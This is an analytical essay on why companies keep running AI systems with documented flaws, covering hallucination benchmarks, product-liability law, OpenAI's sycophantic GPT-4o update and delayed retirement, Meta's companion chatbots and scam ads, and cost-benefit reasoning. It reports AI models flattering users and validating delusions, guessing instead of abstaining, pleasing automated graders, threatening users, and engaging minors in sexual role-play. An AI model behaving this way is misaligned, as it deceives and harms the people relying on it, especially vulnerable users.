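# Known Defects in Deployed AI Systems: Why Companies Keep Running Them and What Would Make That Costly

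## What a known defect is, and why every released model has some

A known defect in an AI system is a flaw that someone in the organisation behind the system has documented and that could foreseeably harm people, whether or not a court has called it a defect. The organisation may be the provider, which built the system, or a deployer, which uses it on or for other people. A clinic with a chatbot for patients is a deployer, as is a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. Providers of large language models (the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) test them before release, document many of the faults they find, and release the models anyway. This is often reasonable, since no model has ever been free of faults. Sometimes people get hurt, and a court then has to determine what the company knew.

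Disputes about such cases become confused when people don't separate three questions: whether there is a flaw, who knew about it, and whether anyone disclosed it.

A system has a flaw if it does something that the people relying on it would not expect and that could hurt someone. Whether the flaw is known depends on who has noticed it and where it is recorded. An engineer may have logged it in a bug tracker that no executive reads, or a deployer may have many complaints that the provider has never seen. Disclosure, too, is always to particular people. A provider can publish a failure rate in a system card, the technical document released with a new model, without that information ever reaching the patient who gets a wrong answer from a clinic's chatbot.

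The definition includes only documented defects, which excludes hunches and hindsight. But it also means that a company that never looks for faults has no known defects, which gives some companies a reason not to look.

### Why failures come as rates

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a fault to particular instructions and rewrite them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) contrast such hand-coded, deterministic instructions with AI systems, which run on probabilistic rules learned from large amounts of data.

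In a language model, those rules are billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, first so that the model predicts its training text well, and then so that its answers score well with human or automated graders. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. A tester who wants to know whether the model invents court cases has to ask many times and report how often it does.

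Nor can a developer delete the fault, because no single weight holds the tendency to invent court cases. Developers can retrain the model on new examples, change what the graders reward, add a filter or rewrite the standing instructions. Retraining in particular shifts probabilities well beyond the cases the developer had in mind, so an update can bring faults of its own. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from an independent firm that benchmarks AI models, has a fresh example. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the firm's overall index in November 2026. On one of the coding tests, though, it scored 14 points lower than its predecessor, because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. (The scores don't reveal which change in training was responsible.)

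### An example: how often models guess

One failure rate will serve to make this concrete. When a model does not know a fact, it can decline to answer or it can make something up, which the field calls hallucination. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this. They gave models difficult factual questions with short, exact answers, no search tools and no documents, and instructed them to answer only if confident. A second model then graded each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

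incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of the test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law, and its scores are not comparable with those from 2025.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did, although it scores 5 points higher on the overall index.

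It is easy to misread 59% as the share of the model's answers that are false. The denominator leaves out everything the model got right, and a model that knows a lot has few questions left to guess on. For three of the models, the published scores allow a fuller picture:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
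| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |

(The approximate figures follow by arithmetic from the hallucination rate and either the share of right answers or the net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones.)

Opus 5.5 knows more, so someone who can check its answers might well prefer it. Argon doesn't fully answer half the questions, but a person who would act on a wrong answer and can't check it is better off with Argon. A provider could eliminate wrong answers entirely by releasing a model that declines every question. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have come fourth of the 36 they tested on their net score, though nobody would have a use for it.

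I think the evidence only partly supports the view that the guessing rate is a plain trade-off with no one at fault.

The rate depends partly on what developers choose to reward. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with probability p of being right earns p on average by guessing and zero by leaving a blank, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, a guess earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which beats a blank only when p is above one half. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues, citing earlier work, hold that these benchmarks reinforce overconfidence during training. Developers can also lower the rate without making the model less useful. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6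 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The fact that every model has faults therefore doesn't excuse any particular fault at any particular level.

### The legal terms

Lawyers use "defect" more narrowly. American law matters most here because many of the largest providers are American. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law and the usual reference, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked neck on a single bottle. A design defect is present in every unit, and under the Restatement the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about such a risk. Because every copy of a model has the same weights,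 nearly all complaints about its behaviour concern design or warnings.

Under strict liability, a seller pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every possible care. Under negligence, the injured person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. The contrast is sharpest for manufacturing defects. For design and warning defects, the Restatement bases liability on foreseeable risks, which brings strict liability close to negligence and makes the company's knowledge important under both. It is debatable whether a model is a "product". *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the Restatement refers to tangible property, while the general duty of reasonable care applies to any actor whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm.

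Mukherjee and Chang also argue that the autonomy of modern AI systems obscures the foreseeability and intent on which liability depends. This is a serious problem when a system does something nobody imagined, but much less so when the provider's own test report describes the behaviour.

In law, a company has actual knowledge of what its people knew, and constructive knowledge of what they would have learned with reasonable care. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Knowing a failure rate is not the same as intending harm. A provider may be certain that some user will act on a false answer, but American courts generally find intent only if the defendant wanted the harm or knew it was practically certain to happen to a particular person or small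 group.

Companies know things only through people, so courts generally treat what an employee learns about matters within the job as the company's knowledge. This rule is harder to apply when one employee knows that a model gives bad dosage advice, another knows that a client is about to offer it to patients, and the two never talk. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add up what different employees knew. In a 2010 case against the contractor SAIC, another appeals court refused to let the government prove a knowing fraud by combining innocent pieces of knowledge. Combining employees' knowledge therefore works better for showing that a company had the facts than for showing that it had a guilty mind.

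The rank of the person who knew about a defect matters most for punitive damages, which are awarded beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter. Most states require something like malice or conscious disregard of a danger. California, home to several leading providers, generally also requires that an officer, director or managing agent was involved. A warning that reached only a junior engineer may therefore support a claim for compensation but not for punitive damages.

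Plaintiffs learn about such warnings mainly through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence. It also covers what employees tell the company's lawyers to get that advice, but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer on a test result does not make the result privileged. Under the crime-fraud exception, the privilege does not apply if the client sought the advice to further a crime or fraud.

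### Accepted limitation or defect?

If a provider has documented how often its model guesses, and a false answer could foreseeably hurt someone, that guessing rate is a known defect in the broad sense, whether or not the provider has published it. The rate alone doesn't determine whether it is also a defect in the legal sense or a limitation that users have accepted.

Vendors tend to treat hallucination as a limitation, at least in their security programmes. Piao and colleagues studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of faults from outsiders. They found seven mentions of hallucination in the vendors' policies, six of which put it out of scope. When vendors excluded AI faults of any kind, some called the behaviour expected, some saw no measurable security impact, and OpenAI's policy described certain issues as ones that "cannot be fixed directly". These programmes exist to catch security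 holes, so an exclusion doesn't prove indifference. But an expected fault isn't necessarily acceptable, and a vendor that accepts a risk is often accepting it on other people's behalf.

A court applying the Restatement would ask whether a reasonable alternative existed. Argon's 4% is some evidence that one does, though a defendant would answer that Argon gets far fewer questions right. The use matters too, since a model that is fine for drafting quiz questions may be unreasonable for answering patients' questions about drug doses without a search tool or a human check. The court would also consider the warning. Readers can't tell from a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" whether to expect a fabrication once a year or several times a day, and hardly any of the people at risk will see a benchmark figure on a specialist website.

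Published figures also depend on who measures them and how, and they can change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI improved some of GPT-6 Astra's figures and kept changing others after the launch. A deployer that chose the model based on a figure would need to know which version of that figure it had read.

### Three situations

A flaw is disclosed and accepted when the provider states it and the people who bear the risk can understand the statement and act on it. Many disclosures fall short of that. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there was more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". The remark was candid, but a deployer could not have planned around it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes it and describes Astra much more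 bluntly, as a model that struggles to work out what the user wants and is good at pleasing AI graders.

A company may know about a flaw and not disclose it. Suppose testers find that a model gives dangerous dosage advice in 3% of a certain kind of conversation, a manager reads the report, and the company releases the model without a change or a warning. The company then has actual knowledge of the flaw, which strengthens a claim for negligence or failure to warn. If senior people were involved, the company could also face punitive damages. Real cases are usually less clear. For example, before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, some testers had said the model felt slightly off.

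In other cases, nobody looked for the flaw. People put language models to more uses than any provider could test, so even a careful company will miss some faults. Other faults would have shown up in an afternoon of testing, and a court can find that the company should have known about them. Proving this is harder than producing a memo that shows the company did know. Punitive damages are harder still to win, because it is difficult to show that a company consciously disregarded a danger nobody there had noticed.

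Outsiders can make a provider aware of a flaw. A benchmark firm that publishes a model's guessing rate makes it hard for the provider to claim ignorance, and a researcher who reports a fault creates a dated record. But the report has to reach the provider, and Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the vendors they studied had no public channel for receiving one.

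## How a documented flaw gets past a release or withdrawal decision

When a warning does reach a provider, it is only one piece of the evidence managers consider. When they decide whether to release a model, they also have benchmark scores, safety results, comments from staff who tried the model and usage figures from a trial. They have often promised someone a launch date as well. With all this to consider, they can give the warning too little weight without ever deciding to ignore it.

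OpenAI has described its procedure for releasing a model. Developers train several candidate versions and test them. Staff try the best ones by hand and report what bothers them. The company then gives one version to a small share of users and watches how they respond. Someone with authority weighs the results and objections against the schedule, then approves the release or holds it back. Afterwards, complaints and new usage figures come in, and the company either reconsiders the decision or lets it stand. Withdrawing an old model is a similar decision, except that people already rely on the model and may protest if it goes.

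### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and became ChatGPT's default model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. The company withdrew the update within days and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The two accounts agree on most points, though OpenAI was writing about its own mistake and some of the employees spoke anonymously.

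The fault came from the reward signals, the scores that steer a model's training. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when developers tested it separately.

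OpenAI checked the combined update in four ways. One was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares how the groups behave.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Prepared questions on maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
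| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers found it slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |

A bad result mattered more in some rows than in others. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress over time. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

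Inside the company, the update was called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

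OpenAI then had to decide whether to act on good test results or on what it called the "subjective flags" of its expert testers. It launched the model, and a week later it wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

The accounts differ on a point that affects whether HH had a known defect when it was released. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to the Times article, a team discussed sycophancy by name, apparently before the launch. Both could be true. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the team may have discussed it in general but recorded a weaker concern about this version. If so, the people who decided to release HH got a vaguer warning than their colleagues could have given them.

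Those people have not been publicly identified either. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who approved it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists this as an open question, along with the contents of OpenAI's internal pre-launch documents. The answers may still come out, because 42 state attorneys general demanded in June 2026 records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

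### Measured engagement and unmeasured harm

OpenAI had good data on whether people came back to ChatGPT. In early 2023 it had hired an audience-measurement firm to count how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important metric.

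It had nothing comparable on distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team that investigated misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological trouble. If a version had made such trouble more common, the results would not have shown it.

Even a company that did count such cases could miss them in a small trial. Suppose it gives a new version to 10,000 users and leaves another 10,000 on the old one. If 50% of the old group and 52% of the new group come back each day, the gap is nearly three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups like these, here about 0.7 percentage points). An analyst would take it as real. Now consider a rare harm. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs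 of psychosis or mania, which is 7 people in 10,000. If the new version doubled that rate, the trial would show about 14 cases against 7, too few to rule out chance. Across 800 million weekly users, the same doubling would mean another 560,000 people. (The group sizes and the doubling are invented for illustration, and OpenAI's estimate counts signs in conversations, whatever caused them.)

A company can have reliable usage figures after a few days, when its evidence of harm is still a handful of odd conversations and a tester's unease. Managers who insist on numbers before they hold back a release will therefore tend to go ahead with it.

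Deadlines make it harder still to act on a doubt. OpenAI's account mentions no fixed date for the April 2025 update, but there was one for GPT-4o's original release a year earlier. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, the company's leaders set a launch date in May 2024, and the safety staff had to fit their tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI invited employees to the launch party before the testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the team responsible said the week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed", and OpenAI denied cutting corners. Many employees had expected the model to pass, and there is no report that the tests found a serious fault, so this is evidence of pressure on the process, not evidence that anyone hid a flaw.

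In April 2024, the same team had agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. With a plan like that, managers can act on a bad result without delaying the launch.

Such a plan helps only if someone has the authority to use it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of risks and advised the company's leaders, who made the decision. The Model Behavior team objected to HH, but this did not stop the launch. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. These changes would matter, but as of July 2025, Georgetown Law's technologists noted that OpenAI had published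 only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### Back to a version with the same fault

HH lasted about three days. Users complained at once, and some asked ChatGPT to assess absurd business ideas for fun and posted the praise they got. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI told users in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior".

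The earlier version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman, the chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because it would lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore kept using a model with a publicly acknowledged flaw.

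In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle disaster ten years earlier, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for how organizations come to live with faults like this. In 1981 engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion, but the shuttle had come home safely, so the engineers analysed the damage, worked out a safety margin and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. More flights came back with damaged rings, and each safe return made the next decision easier.

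The night before the space shuttle Challenger's unusually cold launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying. NASA's managers wanted figures, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger and could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven astronauts died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. Over five years, she argued, they had come to accept more damage to the O-rings that sealed the booster joints.

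Part of this also applies to GPT-4o. Boisjoly had much the same difficulty as the testers who found HH slightly off. A baseline can also drift when a company compares each version mainly with the one before it. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. A small increase in flattery with each update might never seem serious, and GG looked restrained compared with HH.

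But the comparison with NASA is loose. NASA had years to get used to eroded O-rings, while OpenAI had a month to get used to GG, and Altman plainly did not think its manner was normal. The return to GG is explained at least as well by a simple trade-off in which the company accepted some flattery to keep better coding.

Vaughan's idea fits the longer history better. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The subject came up again in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing search engine,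 running on OpenAI's technology, threatened users and told a Times columnist that it loved him. It also came up in 2024, when testers of a new voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you". Krueger said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But OpenAI still had no test for it when HH was ready for release.

OpenAI also had a more recent warning from a study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prompted by the voice mode. The study surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice turned out not to matter, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It's unclear from this whether heavy use harms people or people in difficulty use ChatGPT more. The researchers published the study in March 2025, the same month GG came out and Altman and other executives began receiving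 strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

One idea from the study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company set the idea aside for months, until reports came in of severe effects on some users. The criticism of the study may have been fair, but OpenAI had launched HH based on an A/B test that didn't measure users' wellbeing at all.

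### Retirement, return and removal

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT. The removal surprised many people, including the programmer Simon Willison. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes Reddit as full of unhappy users. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, which many found cold. Platformer called the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history.

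OpenAI yielded almost at once. Altman told Reddit users that GPT-4o would come back for subscribers and that the company "will watch usage to determine how long to support it", DesignRush reported. Later that month, Altman conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025).

Usage was an odd test for this model because its risks were closely tied to what brought users back. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reported that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. Staff credited the model with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

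When OpenAI restored the model in August, it knew about the defect and had already described the risks in specific terms. In May it had written that this kind of behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Altman had also said the problem affected more than one update.

There was still a case for doing so. Some subscribers had built creative work around GPT-4o and wanted time to move. Others were deeply attached to it, and one, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Removing such a model overnight can also hurt people. OpenAI limited the risk by offering GPT-4o only to paying users, who later had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. But the people willing to pay for it and look for it were probably the most attached, and OpenAI's own study had found the worst outcomes among the heaviest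 users. A fixed end date would have given subscribers time to adjust, but OpenAI did not set one until the following January.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Late that month, users asked many questions about GPT-4o during a livestream. Altman answered that some users really loved it, that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", and that paying adults would keep it for now.

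OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention sycophancy or harm. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also justified it in internal meetings by saying the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes. By then OpenAI faced more than a dozen lawsuits over users' deaths and breakdowns. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy on the day it left ChatGPT. Outside developers could keep building products with it for the time being.

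OpenAI started withdrawing HH after three days but took more than nine months to withdraw the milder version. Anyone could see HH's flattery and post it online, while the milder version's worst effects appeared slowly in private conversations.

### Meta's AI companions

In early 2024, Meta released chatbots that could act as companions, including romantic ones. Its staff wrote about the danger to minors early on. New Mexico's attorney general obtained some of their messages for a lawsuit against the company, and they became public in January 2026. This account comes from a Reuters report published by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The state chose which messages to file, and Meta says the state chose selectively.

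In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product that let adults create romantic companions under the age of 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become the main use of the companions among teenagers. He asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" and predicted a public backlash.

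The state alleges that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drove the company to reject its safety staff's recommendations. The messages only partly support this, because several disputes were going on at once.

Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with the safety staff that adults should not be able to create underage romantic companions. An employee reported in February 2024 that he wanted to block this, and that he also wanted to keep companions from having sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, cited these directions as proof that even the selected documents do not support the state's case. But the directions do not clearly cover older teenagers, or romantic conversations that are not explicit. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed", to present its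 approach in terms of choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

The messages about parental controls are more damaging. In March 2024 one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". In the same exchange, employees discussed work on romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18. The employee was relaying second-hand what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and the filing included no messages from him. Still, Stone's reply, as Reuters reported it, addressed explicit conversations and underage characters but not the controls.

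If the employee's account is right, managers can set aside an explicit warning without disputing it. The safety staff had identified the users at risk and the behaviour that endangered them, and had asked for a specific remedy. The managers of the AI product could end the discussion by citing a decision from above, which the safety staff had no power to reverse.

Over a year later, in April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's companion chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age. In August, Reuters reported that Meta's written guidelines for chatbots called it acceptable to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta said that the approval had been an error and that it was changing its policies. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that a company representative had described the passages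 as hypotheticals, not policy. Whether or not they were policy, a guideline like that is an example of normalization of deviance, because a reviewer who followed it would have had no reason to report a romantic chat with a child.

Meta announced new parental tools in October 2025. In January 2026, about 22 months after the exchange about parental controls, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a version with those controls was ready. In March a jury in the New Mexico case ordered the company to pay $375 million in penalties (Fortune, 2026). But the state had filed that case before the companions came out, over broader child safety failures.

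### Vague and explicit warnings

A sycophancy test might well have changed OpenAI's decision in April 2025. Testers could have run the old version and the new one, HH, on the same few hundred conversations and reported how often each endorsed a bad idea or a delusion. The people deciding would then have had a rate of sycophancy to weigh against the rate of return visits, though they might still have released HH.

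Meta's safety staff could make their point without a test, but they needed either the authority to insist on it or someone outside the product group to appeal to. OpenAI's promise of better evaluations would have done little for them. Its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch is closer to what they needed, but the company can waive such a rule when its chief executive wants to release the product.

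The GPT-4o case also shows that a vague warning can become explicit without forcing a decision. OpenAI knew far more about the model's effects in October 2025 than it had in April, yet it kept the model available for another three and a half months.

OpenAI did stop one product before release, an "adult mode" that would have allowed sexually explicit conversations in ChatGPT. Altman announced it in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the company's eight outside advisers on wellbeing all agreed that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. OpenAI kept working on it. Its age check at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter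 out. After two delays, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

These warnings were as explicit as Meta's, and one included an error rate. But the advisers' objections alone had not been enough, and the feature had no users yet who could protest losing it. Some investors had also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The upside of GPT-4o was larger while it was bringing in millions of new users.

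## When leaving a defect in place costs less than fixing it

Managers who keep a flawed system running because it brings in users are weighing a gain against a risk of harm. Lawyers and economists have a standard formula for this comparison, from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge Anna C, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside it. Two men working from a tug adjusted the lines carelessly, and all six barges broke loose. The Anna C drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near its bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

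Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is at fault if B < P × L. Hand put no figures into the formula. Barges were constantly being moved in the wartime harbor, which made an accident fairly likely, and an attendant who stayed aboard during working hours could have limited the damage. Hand accepted that the barge must not be the attendant's "prison". The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

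For an AI system with a known defect, B is what the company gives up by fixing or withdrawing it, and P × L, the probability of harm times its size, is the expected harm if the company does neither. Outsiders seldom have good figures for B, P or L. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a system's own internal risk assessments could supply P and L, since plaintiffs can obtain such records in discovery.

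### The company's version

Hand's formula counts harm to everyone. A company that counts only money will consider just the part it expects to pay for. Let b be the company's monthly gain from leaving the system as it is, compared with withdrawing it, and let h be the monthly harm to other people. (h already allows for how likely the harm is, so it corresponds to Hand's P × L.) Let p be the chance that a harm leads to payment, and m the multiple of the harm that the company then pays, so that m = 1 is exact compensation. The company keeps going as long as

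b > p × m × h.

Society loses whenever h > b, provided that b captures everything of value that would go if the system did.

As an invented example, suppose b is $20 million, h is $60 million, p is 0.1 and m is 1. The company's expected liability is 0.1 × 1 × $60 million, or $6 million a month. It therefore gains $14 million for each month the system stays up, while society as a whole loses $40 million. Managers can reach this result even if they fully believe their engineers' report.

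The probability p that a company has to pay for harm its system causes can be as low as 0.1 even if the company hides nothing. Some victims never connect the harm to the system, others can't prove the connection, and many can't afford a lawyer.

### Scam ads at Meta

Staff at Meta came close to writing this comparison down. The system involved was not a language model but the automated system that sells and places ads on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Jeff Horwitz described the company's internal documents in a November 2025 Reuters article, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

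According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, such as ads that falsely claimed to come from a well-known brand. Its staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion and concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads. According to the same document, the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy and said the documents gave a selective picture.

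The comparison differs from the inequality above. The $3.5 billion is revenue, and Meta would have lost less than that by blocking the ads, because other advertisers would have bought some of the space. But Meta received that revenue every six months, while the $1 billion was an estimate of the total penalties. The comparison counted the victims' losses, h, only through what regulators might charge for them.

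Horwitz also reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take any action that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it did work as a limit, it would have ruled out any fix that cost more, however many people the fix protected.

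In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

The estimate of $1 billion may be too low. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a new state lawsuit, which also alleges that Meta helped create such ads. Meta has faced far larger sums in other matters: $17.1 billion in a deal with 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*) and $25 billion over its statements on data privacy (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). A company that decides by comparing costs has to estimate p and m years ahead and may get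 them wrong.

### Raising the multiple

In the invented example, the company would withdraw the system if the multiple m were above about 3.3 ($20 million ÷ $6 million). But a court would have to know the company's gain to choose that multiple.

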